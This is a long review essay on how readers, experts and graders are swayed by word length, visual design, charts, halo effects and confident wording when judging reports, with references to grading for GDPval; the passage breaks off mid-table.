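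Replacing words using a thesaurus often introduces clumsy synonyms, so the inflated essays may simply have been worse. To check, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones, which should also have introduced clumsy choices. The 85 participating students still rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, by 4.80 to 4.26 out of 7 (0.44 SD). In another experiment, 39 students read one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who knew he had written it rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after reading the harder one.

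The statistical support is weak, though. Oppenheimer reports the comparison of the three essay versions as significant at the 5% level, but his test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The p-value is about 0.06 for the Descartes translations and almost exactly 0.05 for the dissertation abstract. He also found that a hard-to-read typeface lowered ratings of the author in an experiment with 51 students, while a faint printout raised them in one with 27, perhaps because readers blamed the printer and overcorrected. Larger studies since then have found little effect of legibility on judgments of truth. At most, the three experiments on wording consistently suggest a modest penalty for needlessly long words among students.

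The first experiment offers only limited evidence on whether clear prose exposes weak work. The essays varied in quality, and long words did not detectably hurt the good ones more or less than the bad ones, which favours ease over understanding as the explanation. But Oppenheimer used six essays in three versions each, so only about four students read each version of an essay, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in the effect.

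Oppenheimer doubted that the results would apply to experts. Experts find their own jargon easy to read, and they may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

### When experts prefer harder prose

In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) claimed to have found support for what he called the Dr. Fox hypothesis. He proposed that experts who can't understand a message from a respectable source assume it must be clever, partly to justify the time they have spent on it. The hypothesis is named after an actor who gave a nonsense lecture to educated professionals as "Dr. Fox". The audience called the lecture clear and stimulating.

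He took the conclusions of four papers from management journals, including one of his own, and rewrote them to be easier to read. He cut unnecessary words, mostly adverbs and adjectives, replaced hard words with easy ones and split long sentences. For two of the papers he also wrote a harder version. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. It is the average sentence length plus the percentage of words with three or more syllables, multiplied by 0.4. The easy versions scored between 7.6 and 10.2, the originals between 14.0 and 16.7, and the hard versions above 21.

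Thirty-two management academics, most of whom had refereed for journals, read these passages and rated the competence of the research on a seven-point scale. The easy versions averaged about 3.3, compared with about 4.1 for the originals, a statistically significant difference. Armstrong concluded that academics are impressed by less readable articles.

Armstrong's own figures don't quite support that conclusion. Making the original journal passages harder to read didn't raise their scores, which fell slightly from 3.9 and 4.3 to 3.6 and 4.1. The academics did mark down the easy versions, which Armstrong notes were much easier than even the easiest management journals. They may have done so because the passages no longer sounded like research, or because some of the adverbs and adjectives he cut were qualifications that a careful researcher would keep.

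The disagreement with Feld and colleagues is therefore fairly small. Their editors lowered the reading level of the introductions only from 15.3 years of schooling to 14.7, on a similar formula, so the edited papers still read like economics papers. Armstrong simplified academic prose to the level of a school textbook. Experts could well rate writing higher after the first change and lower after the second. Feld and colleagues also point out that they had 30 papers to Armstrong's four, used professional editors, and had economists judge whole papers instead of a single section. Their evidence is stronger, but Armstrong's result is still a reason to doubt that simpler prose always looks better to specialists.

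### Lawyers and plain contracts

Contracts are a good place to look for the penalty Armstrong described, because legal writing has such a distinctive style. In 2023 Martínez, Mollica and Gibson published two preregistered experiments in which lawyers read contract extracts, either in dense legal language or in a simpler version with the same meaning. The lawyers understood and remembered less of the dense extracts, according to the summary quoted in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. SciTechDaily reports that they also rated the simpler contracts higher in overall quality and thought clients were more likely to sign them.

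These results support the idea that experts' preference for clear prose can be more than a bias. Lawyers understood plain contracts better, so those who preferred them had a practical reason to. They also didn't seem to treat difficult language as a sign of good legal thinking, which makes sense if it is little evidence of the drafter's ability. Contract lawyers mostly work from existing templates, as Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* explains, so the drafter may simply have copied a convoluted clause.

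Ken Adams, a contract-drafting specialist who runs the Adams Drafting site, thinks the experiments unfairly favoured plain language. The dense extract he examined included words that are rare even in contracts. He searched the contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days and found "scienter" in 13, "hereinbefore" in 201 and "hereunder" in more than 9,000. He considers the "simple" extract ordinary legalese. If he is right, the lawyers were choosing between an extreme style and a familiar one, and their choice doesn't show that they would welcome prose far plainer than they are used to. The academics in Armstrong's research also preferred the familiar style.

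Adams also objects that Martínez and colleagues asked the lawyers to rate enforceability. He compares this to asking whether the earth is flat, since two extracts that mean the same thing are equally enforceable. But a question with a known answer is useful for finding bias. The lawyers rated the plain contracts better in several ways but equally enforceable, so their preference for the prose did not affect their answer to a legal question on which the two versions did not differ. Lawyers are trained to assess enforceability, and a short extract gives them most of what they need to do so.

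## Visual design and credibility

Readers can compare the layout of two reports at a glance, but they have to read the prose to judge it. Legible type seems to do little to make a claim more believable, but layout, images and charts could change what readers think of a report and its author. Most of the research on these effects concerns websites and investment documents, and the people judging them were often members of the public.

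### How looks could change belief

Suppose the two analysts present their scanner recommendations as slides. One deck has aligned columns, a single accent colour and a chart of costs by year. The other has crowded text boxes and a stretched logo.

The manager will form an impression of each deck before reading it, and that impression may affect how they interpret it. Williams cites research on rapid visual judgments to argue that people then look for good or bad qualities that confirm their first reaction. The manager might see the missing maintenance costs as a sensible simplification in the tidy deck but as carelessness in the messy one.

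The manager may also take the tidy design as a sign of careful analysis. That makes sense only if the same person did both, so it doesn't hold if the company's design department laid out the document.

Good design also makes a deck easier to use, because clear headings and a labelled chart help the manager find the year-five costs quickly.

These explanations predict different results. If the manager learns that a designer formatted the tidy deck, the formatting should no longer suggest that the analyst was careful, but the first impression might persist. If good design helps by making a deck easier to navigate, it should help a sound deck more than a flawed one, because it would expose the flawed deck's gaps. Most studies of visual design only compare better-looking documents with worse-looking ones, so they can't distinguish between the explanations.

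### What people noticed on websites in 2002

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues at Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab asked 2,684 people to judge 100 live websites on ten topics, such as finance, health and news, for *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002). Each participant visited two sites on the same topic, picked the more credible one and could leave comments.

Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by subject, and a third settled their disagreements. The look of the site (layout, typography, images and colours) came up in 46.1% of comments, more than any other subject. The structure of the information came up in 28.5%, and its accuracy in 14.3%. On finance sites, 54.6% of comments mentioned the look and only 8.0% mentioned accuracy. Fogg and colleagues suggest that people may not have known enough to judge financial information, so they relied on looks, reputation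 and the company's apparent motives.

The 46.1% includes complaints as well as praise, and it doesn't measure how much design changed anyone's verdict. In Fogg and colleagues' theory, a feature affects credibility when people notice it and then judge it to be good or bad, but counting comments measures only whether people noticed it.

In a companion study, *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Julianne Stanford and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to judge the same ten sites in their field that the public had judged. Each expert compared five pairs of sites, then ranked all ten, commenting along the way. The table shows how often comments mentioned three of the topics. Three of the public's figures are calculated from the differences between groups that Stanford and colleagues report.

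| Subject of comment | Public, health sites | Health experts | Public, finance sites | Finance experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the site | 41.8% | 7.6% | 54.6% | 16.4% |
| Name, reputation or affiliations | 16.5% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| Scope and amount of information | 33.0% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 40.3% |

Health experts also cared whether a site named its sources, which came up in 25.8% of their comments. Finance experts often mentioned the company's motives (35.8%) and bias (29.9%). When experts did mention design, they often used it to mark a site down. One finance expert objected to gaudy colours and scrolling text, and a health expert thought a flashy site might be offering the latest sound bite instead of sound science. Still, a professional look ranked ninth among 30 features that experts rated for their effect on the believability of sites in their field.

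The health experts mentioned accuracy itself in only 1.5% of their comments, and the finance experts never mentioned it. The experts too were relying on cues, though reputation and named sources are probably better cues to medical accuracy than colour schemes. One health expert was ready to trust the US National Institutes of Health site without looking at it.

The contrast between the two groups is less secure than it looks in the table. The percentages imply about 66 comments from the health experts and 67 from the finance experts, so the 7.6% for design is about five comments. The two groups also worked under different conditions. To encourage careful answers, the researchers paid each expert $100, recorded the expert's name, and mentioned the well-known consumer organisation behind the project. Members of the public knew nothing about the sponsor and earned $5 for a charity. A doctor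 writing under her own name has good reason to mention sources and leave out the colours, even if the colours influenced her.

The reasons people give can also be misleading. People in an earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but fewer than 1% of comments in the Stanford study mentioned privacy policies. Someone might likewise choose the bank they have heard of and then write about its colours, because colours are easier to describe.

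Fogg and colleagues also caution that their category for looks was very broad, and that people clicking through sites to help a charity had little motive to examine them closely. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a standard theory of persuasion, predicts that such people will rely on surface cues. Fogg and colleagues expected design to still matter to highly motivated readers, but less.

The two groups gave different reasons but ranked the sites in much the same order. The correlation between the experts' and the public's rankings is about 0.86 for health and 0.82 for finance (1 means identical rankings). Perhaps the better sites also tended to look better, which would make design a somewhat valid cue to quality, or perhaps famous names influenced both groups more than their comments suggest. The main exception was ShareBuilder, a discount broker that the public ranked third and the experts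 joint seventh. One member of the public liked its organised look and the smiling man on the page, while the experts thought it pushed people to trade too often.

In 2002, websites varied widely in how professional they looked. If nearly every site now looks competent, appearance is probably a weaker cue to credibility than it was then.

### Historians and fact-checkers

Academics can also misjudge a source by its appearance when they know little about its subject. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Historians seemed a good choice because they assess the reliability of documents for a living.

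In one task, participants compared articles about school bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against programmes that focus on particular groups of bullied pupils. Participants had up to five minutes per site and could look at anything else online.

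Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for an accurate, well-supported description of each organisation, one for a vague answer and none for a wrong one. For the College, fact-checkers averaged 2.0 points, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 15 of the 25 students picked the College.

The College's site looked like a sober medical source, with an official-looking logo, a .org address and no advertising. The article had an abstract, short headings and a doctor's name. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references, which several took as evidence that they could trust the site. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, but the others included an online dictionary and two news blogs.

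MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's later explanation that scholarly publishing has overlapping safeguards to keep citations reliable, which unfamiliar websites lack. If he is right, the historians had learned in their training to trust footnotes, which works well in academic journals, and they applied that habit to websites, where anyone can add a list of references.

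The fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for the eight historians who left at all. The checkers opened new browser tabs to search for what others had written about the organisation, a technique that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One checker left after eight seconds, read the College's Wikipedia entry and some of the sources it linked to, and had an accurate account of both the group and the article in under two minutes.

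The second task produced a similar result. The site minimumwage.com described its parent as a non-profit research organisation, but a public relations firm that lobbies for the restaurant and hotel industries had created both the site and its parent. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, as did six historians and 40% of the students. The third task was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit. The fact-checkers were the slowest group, but they checked their answers most carefully.

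These results are a poor guide to how experts judge work in their own field. The historians were not experts in paediatrics or wage policy, so they were closer to lay judges with good research habits. Two of the ten searched much as the fact-checkers did, and the groups were so small that a few different recruits could have changed the averages. Wineburg and McGrew also studied existing sites without changing their design, so their study can't show how much the logo mattered compared with the references. They think participants would surely have done better with an hour per task, which is about what a GDPval grader has for each comparison.

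A grader also can't look up the author of an unlabelled document. The nearest equivalent to leaving the page is to open the reference files or look up a source the document cites. Graders who read only a well-made deck, however closely, may make the same mistake as the historians.

### Annual reports and pitch decks

Annual reports and pitch decks are more like professional deliverables than websites are. The University of Michigan's *Attractive annual reports may help struggling companies lure investors* (2002) describes an experiment in which executives on a management programme invested chips in companies based on mock annual reports. Layout and images influenced their choices when the financial figures were missing or confusing, but the executives relied on the figures when they were clear.

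Claudia Townsend and Suzanne Shu (2010) later tested the same idea in *When and How Aesthetics Influences Financial Decisions*. In three studies of hypothetical investments, a document's design sometimes affected how people valued a company's stock. The effect was weaker when something drew people's attention to the design. It was also weaker when they were investing in a company for which aesthetics has value in itself, a result Townsend and Shu call paradoxical. Such companies may remind people to think about design, so they notice its influence and discount it.

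Companies with attractive reports may also be better companies, so preferring them could be reasonable. Townsend told Design Observer (2011) that the team had used both real reports, which independent judges rated for looks, and mock-ups with the same number of images, the same subjects and the same colours. The mock-ups are stronger evidence because they hold the company constant.

Glossy reports may carry useful information. George Mason University's *Unpacking the Graphic Content of Annual Reports* (2022) describes an analysis of the annual reports of 1,322 companies from 1994 to 2019. The researchers measured the ratio of visuals to text and looked for sudden increases from one year to the next. They argue that graphics can help managers hint at strengths that do not yet appear in the accounts. If so, investors have some reason to respond to them. However, the researchers did not control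 which companies added graphics, so other changes at those companies could explain part of the pattern.

Some studies have found that details that should be irrelevant affect how business plans are judged. Chan and Park (2015), in *How images and color in business plans influence venture investment screening decisions*, combined a field study with controlled experiments. They found that red in a plan consistently lowered its chance of a favourable judgment at the screening stage, and partial support for a benefit from product images. They also predicted that blue would help, but their summary of findings does not mention a benefit from it.

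Simpler designs are not always more effective. The Lazaridis Institute's *What's in a logo when it comes to crowdfunding?* reports that more complex logos can increase the money people invest in new ventures, because backers see them as more original. If ease of processing were all that mattered, complex logos should do worse, but these backers seem to have taken complexity as a sign of innovation.

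The largest experiment used pitch decks, the slides that new companies send to investors. *Judging a Pitch by Its Cover?* reports three online experiments and a preregistered randomised trial with nearly 34,000 investors. The researchers invented a software company and a healthcare company, then varied the visual design of each deck and the quality of the business it described. According to their replication report, *Field Experiment*, they emailed 39,977 potential investors and tracked who opened the link.

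| Investors' response | Better design | Better substance |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the deck | +34% | +35% |
| Slides viewed | +12% | +12% |
| Positive reactions | +111% | +121% |
| Likelihood to invest | No increase | Increase |

Design attracted nearly as much attention and goodwill as substance did, but only substance made people more willing to invest. The researchers attribute this difference to investment decisions depending more on deliberate thought and less on feeling. *Online Experiments* makes clear that the investment figure comes from what people in the online experiments said they would do, so no money changed hands. The percentage increases could also start from a low base, since few people reply warmly to an unsolicited email.

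Investors can ignore an ugly deck, so good design helps a company get their attention. A GDPval grader has to read both documents before choosing the better one, which is more like deciding whether to invest. That gives some reason to expect design to affect a careful verdict less than a first reaction. But the comparison is loose, because graders judge presentation as well as substance and have no money at stake.

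Very little of the evidence on visual design comes from professionals judging reports or slides in their own field. The pitch-deck trial comes closest, but its investors were screening strangers' proposals with no source files to check. The health and finance experts judged consumer websites, and the historians worked outside their subject. None of these studies had, say, accountants compare two decks with identical figures and different designs.

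### Charts as persuasion

Charts can add information as well as polish, but Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's *Blinded with Science* (2016) claimed that even a trivial chart makes a text more persuasive. Participants read a short description of a drug trial, and some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated figures from the text. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with about 68% of those who read only the text. Tal and Wansink argued that people associate charts with science, so a chart gives a claim scientific authority even if it adds no information.

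Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) tested another explanation in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* They suspected that the chart had helped people understand how well the drug worked. In four replications with 623 participants recruited online, the text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly. They concluded that the persuasive effect, if real, may appear only under special conditions.

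The failed replications do not rule out every effect of charts on trust. The drug experiments tested one small chart beside a short text, with judges who were not pharmacologists. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) reviews reasons to expect easy-to-read graphics to seem more trustworthy, but notes that ease of reading does not always increase trust.

A chart in a professional deck usually adds something that the text doesn't make clear. In the scanner decks, a chart of yearly costs could show the manager when buying becomes cheaper than leasing, which might be hard to see in a paragraph of figures. The manager would be right to prefer the deck that shows this clearly.

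## The halo effect

The manager's first impression of a tidy report matters more if it raises the score for accuracy as well as presentation. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named this spread from one judgment to another the halo effect in 1920, after finding it in army officers' ratings of their men.

### Thorndike's officers

Thorndike (1920) analysed ratings on a US Army scale that covered physical qualities, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities such as loyalty and dependability, and general value to the service. Officers were told to rate each quality independently. Yet when one officer rated 137 aviation cadets, his ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. The pattern was weaker for three other officers, whose ratings for physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with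 leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike still considered these correlations "too high and too even".

The correlations between the ratings were too high because physique is a poor guide to intelligence. Random errors make them even less plausible, since an officer who misjudges some cadets' intelligence and other cadets' physique will produce ratings that correlate less than the qualities themselves do. If such errors accounted for 30% of the variation in each set of ratings, a correlation of 0.51 between the ratings would imply one of about 0.73 between intelligence and physique, which is hard to believe.

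The correlations between the ratings were too similar, because some of the qualities rated should go together much more closely than others. An officer who judged each quality separately would produce a mixture of high and low correlations. If he relied mostly on one general opinion of the cadet, every pair of ratings would correlate to a similar degree.

Thorndike's best evidence came from ratings of pilots. He thought technical flying skill was so specialised that its correlation with general ability as an officer should be at most 0.25, but the average across eight raters was 0.67.

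### Halo or a real connection

Thorndike could make that argument because he had an independent idea of what the correlation should be, which is unusual. Polish can be a valid cue to accuracy, so even a manager who scores every report without error may find that clear reports tend to be accurate. A high correlation between scores for clarity and accuracy could therefore come from a halo effect, a real connection between the qualities, or both.

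Nisbett and Wilson (1977) caution in *The Halo Effect* that a person's ratings of others' likeability and looks can correlate without either judgment affecting the other. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's two ratings will correlate.

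Researchers also disagreed on how to measure the effect. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from the 1970s on rating errors and found inconsistent definitions and methods, so a statistic for "halo" in one article may not mean the same thing in another.

An experiment avoids the problem by changing one quality and keeping the others fixed. If two managers receive the same analysis in different layouts, a gap between their accuracy ratings can't reflect a real difference in accuracy. Assigning enough managers at random also evens out differences in how harshly they mark. Changing only one quality is hard, as Oppenheimer's thesaurus essays showed.

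Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish weak and strong forms of the halo effect. In the weak form, people guess at qualities they can't see. WGLT (2016), a public radio station in Illinois, describes a 1970s experiment in which teachers read identical transcripts and judged prospective students more intelligent if their photographs were more attractive. A transcript gives only partial information about intelligence, so the teachers filled the gap with a stereotype. In the strong form, people misjudge a quality even when they have all the information they need to assess it independently. The strong form is more worrying for graders who have the reference files open.

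### The warm lecturer

Nisbett and Wilson designed their experiment to test the strong form of the halo effect. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed the give and take of class discussion, while in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

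Students liked the warm version much more, rating it 5.48 on an eight-point scale against 3.18 for the cold version. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, while nearly everyone in the cold group disliked it. The reported test statistics imply gaps of about 1.6 SD in liking, 0.9 SD in ratings of appearance and 0.7 SD in ratings of mannerisms and accent.

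The instructor might have smiled more when acting warm, which would have made him look better. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. A group that small could miss a modest difference, and a silent film can't show whether his accent was equally strong in both.

The bigger limitation is that an accent has no correct score. A grader who gives a tidy report a higher mark for the same figures has clearly made a mistake, but it's less clear that someone has made one by finding a likeable man's accent more charming.

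Students didn't notice what had influenced them. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the instructor had changed their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had changed how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less. One student said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cold group could have been partly right if all three features were unattractive to begin with, but then the warm group was wrong to call them neutral.

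GDPval's graders could be just as mistaken in their written justifications. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we should be suspicious when people, even honest ones, assure us that they can judge independently. Warning people may not help much. Ethics Unwrapped's *Halo Effect* lists a 1981 follow-up experiment subtitled *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*.

### Essays with a photograph

Judging an essay is more like judging a professional report than judging an accent is. In 1974 David Landy and Harold Sigall asked 60 male students to rate either a good or a poor essay. Some students saw a photograph of the supposed author, either an attractive or an unattractive woman, and others saw no photograph. Nisbett and Wilson consider this better evidence for the strong form of the halo effect than earlier experiments with photographs alone, because the students could judge the essay by reading it.

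On a nine-point scale, the good essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 6.6 with none and 5.9 with the unattractive one, so the unattractive photograph lowered the score far more than the attractive one raised it. The gap between the two photographs was larger for the poor essay, perhaps because weak work gives a reader more faults to excuse or punish. Only about ten students rated each combination of essay and photograph, so these averages are rough.

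Simply Psychology's *Halo Effect* summarises a study by Hernández-Julián and Peters (2017) that compared the grades the same university students received in courses taught in person and online. Attractive students did better in person, but the advantage disappeared online, where instructors usually can't see them. According to WGLT, men in this study gained nothing from their looks, though earlier work by the sociologist Rachel Gordon found an advantage for both sexes. Gordon called the design clever because earlier studies could not show whether instructors were reacting to looks or to some relevant quality that goes with them.

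The comparison rules out the idea that attractive students are simply better at the subject, because then they would also do better online. They may still earn some of those marks by speaking up more in a classroom. The effect is also not universal. Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, suggest that the influence of attractiveness in universities may be weakening as people become more aware of unconscious bias.

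### Experienced markers

Landy and Sigall's judges were students. John Malouff and his colleagues ran similar experiments with people who mark for a living or are training to. For *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014), they recruited 159 academics, graduate students and others from more than 60 disciplines, who had marked an average of 1,328 written assignments each.

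Two groups of graders first watched and marked a three-minute talk by a student called Cathy. In one film, she was well groomed and gave a detailed, fluent answer. In the other, she was casually dressed and her answer was simple and repetitive. A third group didn't see her speak. All three groups then marked the same short email by Cathy, which contained several typing errors, on the quality of its writing alone.

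Graders who had seen the good talk gave the email 3.4 more marks out of 100 than those who had seen the poor one, a difference of 0.36 SD. Graders who had seen neither talk gave marks in between. The middle grade bands at the universities involved are ten marks wide, so if marks are spread evenly, a shift of 3.4 marks would move about a third of students in those bands into a different band.

The evidence for this figure is shaky. The researchers pulled three extreme marks closer to the rest, and without that adjustment the gap shrinks to 0.31 SD and is no longer significant. They also tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, which makes significance easier to reach. About 105 graders watched a talk, too few to rule out a true effect close to zero or twice the estimate. The group sizes in the paper also add up to 178 rather than 159. In the figure's favour, the team's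 experiment with psychology markers, published in 2013, found a similar gap of 4.2 marks.

*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) pooled experiments in which graders knew something irrelevant about a student, such as ethnicity, appearance or earlier results. It estimates an average effect of 0.36 SD, which means that if two pieces were equally good, the favoured one would get the higher grade about 60% of the time. The effect did not clearly differ between university and primary school work.

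The average of 0.36 SD is a reasonable estimate of the effect in marking, though it may be too high if null results went unpublished. Results vary a good deal between experiments. Malouff and colleagues list some that found bias against female students and others that found bias against male students. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which written reports on students' reputations had no significant effect on the marks academics gave.

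Their remedy is to hide the student's name so that the marker's earlier impression of the student can't affect the grade. GDPval's blinding does the same for a model's reputation, though imperfectly. Anonymity can't prevent a halo effect caused by the document itself, because the grader has to look at it.

### Auditors and odd numbers

Studies of auditors can test whether a general impression affects how professionals read detailed evidence in their own field. Many auditors assess a client's business model and strategy before examining individual accounts. In *The halo effect in business risk audits*, O'Donnell and Schultz (2005) suspected that the broad assessment would influence how auditors read the accounts. In two laboratory experiments, they gave experienced auditors accounts with changes that did not fit what the auditors knew of the client's operations. To give an invented example,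 stock might have jumped in a year when production was flat, which should lead an auditor to assign that account a higher risk.

In O'Donnell and Schultz's study, auditors with a favourable view of the client's strategy were less likely to adjust their risk assessments for inconsistent changes in the accounts than those with an unfavourable view. Auditors who had assessed the client's strategy were also less likely to make these adjustments than those who had not. O'Donnell and Schultz think the overall view changed how much inconsistency the auditors would tolerate. On this explanation, auditors with a good impression see the odd figure but accept an innocent reason for it, much as a manager might excuse missing maintenance costs in a tidy deck.

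*Effects of Strategic Risk Assessment and Accountability on Audit judgments* (Wang, 2006), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, did not confirm the result. It used a different audit case with 40 experienced auditors from two of the Big 4 accounting firms and found no strong evidence of a halo effect. With about ten auditors in each of four conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it weakens the earlier finding but does not refute it. It also tested whether making auditors accountable for their judgments would reduce the bias, and did not find the expected improvement.

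In *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010), 90 audit partners judged a compensating control, a check meant to catch errors that another check misses. Some learned that the client had a serious weakness in an unrelated part of its controls. Those partners wanted the compensating control to be more precise and to be tested more. But knowing the client's overall level of risk did not affect the partners' judgments.

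The partners weren't obviously wrong. A company that neglects one control may well neglect others, so the unrelated weakness could be useful evidence about the control, and extra testing is a sensible response to a client with a poor record. A bias would be clearer if the partners had inspected the control fully and still thought worse of it. The audit evidence suggests that general impressions can influence professionals who have the relevant details in front of them, but it doesn't show that they always do.

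### Two reports, three scores

Suppose the manager scores the two scanner reports from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. Both deserve 6 for accuracy, since their figures match, and 6 for completeness, since both omit the later maintenance costs. The tidy report deserves 8 for clarity and the untidy one 4. Without meaning to, the manager moves each report's accuracy and completeness scores a quarter of the way towards its clarity score.

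| Criterion | Tidy, deserved | Untidy, deserved | Tidy, given | Untidy, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Completeness | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Four points of the gap in the total are fair, because clarity counts, and the other 2 are halo. The carryover rate of a quarter is invented but not extreme. In the experiment with Cathy's email, graders' marks for the two talks differed by about 1.2 SD and their marks for the email by 0.36 SD, so about 0.3 of the difference carried over.

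Suppose the manager decides that presentation shouldn't count and adds up only accuracy and completeness. Both reports deserve 12, but the tidy one still wins by 13 to 11, because dropping the clarity score removes only the open reward for presentation and not its effect on the other two scores. If the untidy report had included one more year of maintenance costs and deserved 7 for completeness, it would deserve to win by 13 to 12, but with the same drift it would lose by 13 to 11.75.

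A halo distorts the total only when one quality has more than its share of influence on the reader's impression. If the manager formed an impression from all three qualities equally and every score moved towards that average, the separate scores would be wrong but the totals would still be 20 and 16. Clarity and layout can have extra influence because readers usually notice them before they can check a figure. Length could too, since padding has raised ratings of criteria it shouldn't affect.

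### One criterion at a time

Telling the manager to judge each quality separately is probably not enough, since Thorndike's officers had that instruction and still showed the halo effect. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* similarly argues that the average rater will not overcome the bias unless the rating scale helps.

One way to reduce the halo effect is to score both reports on one criterion before moving to the next. The manager checks the figures in both reports against the price list and scores accuracy, then scores completeness against a list of what the hospital group asked for, and scores clarity last. The manager hasn't yet settled on a clarity score when judging accuracy, and has to compare one set of figures with the other. If the figures match, it becomes awkward to give the tidy report 6.5 for accuracy and the other 5.5.

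Scoring every report on one criterion before moving to the next works better with thirty reports than with two, because the manager's impression of the first report has more time to fade before they return to score it for completeness. This method also takes longer, and the layout can still influence each score, even when earlier scores can't, because the manager sees it every time.

The marking and audit experiments don't measure how much scoring one criterion at a time would help, because none of them compared it with scoring one document at a time. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving graders reports with identical figures and different layouts, then checking whether the gap in accuracy scores shrinks when they score one criterion at a time. A drop in the correlation between criteria would not be enough to show an improvement, since it could also mean that graders had become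 less accurate.

Simply Psychology recommends using scales that spell out what each score means and averaging several independent raters. A clear description of a 6 for accuracy leaves less room for a general impression to affect the score. Averaging cancels a halo that only one rater has, such as a fondness for a particular chart style, but not one that most raters share. If most people trust a tidy report more, nine graders will overrate it as much as one would, only with less random variation.

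A stricter method would hide the layout from whoever judges accuracy. An assistant could copy the figures and claims from each report into a plain list for someone else to check. That should work for the scanner costs but less well for the recommendation, since judging whether an analyst has weighed the risks sensibly usually requires reading the argument as written.

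## Confident wording

"Leasing will save the group money" and "leasing will probably save the group money, depending on maintenance" lead to the same recommendation, but the first sounds as if its author knows more. Students and other lay people fairly consistently trust the more confident version. It is less clear whether professionals do, and the best evidence comes from trials in which doctors and medical researchers read overstated accounts of research.

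### When trusting confidence is sensible

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a model in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do. As *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains, the model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners are swayed in proportion to the confidence they hear. If both assumptions hold, people will end up believing the right answers, according to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*.

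Suppose the two analysts now disagree about the scanners. One is 90% sure that leasing is cheaper, and the other is 60% sure that buying is. If both are as accurate as they claim and have separate evidence, the manager can multiply their odds. The first analyst's odds for leasing are 9 to 1 and the second's are 4 to 6, which gives combined odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The manager should side with the surer analyst, even without knowing the reasons.

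Suppose the first analyst says "90%" about everything but is right only 60% of the time. The odds that this analyst is right are then 6 to 4, which cancel the other analyst's odds, so the chance that leasing is cheaper is 50%. A manager who takes the 90% at face value will put it at 86%.

The model also requires that speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has little reason to be persuaded by the dealer's confidence. A consultant's report falls between a friend's advice and the dealer's, because the consultant wants the hospital group to choose well but also wants to be hired again. The consultant can also make a written report sound certain just by deleting the word "probably".

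### How well confidence carries knowledge

Pulford and colleagues tested whether better information makes people more confident, and whether that confidence gives them more influence. In their first experiment, pairs of students tried to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. One student had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and they could talk but not show each other the pictures. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. Students with the poor likenesses chose the right face 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people given those likenesses in a pilot without discussion.

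The later experiments used an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

| Task | Students | Better-informed partner's answer prevailed | Worse-informed partner's answer prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
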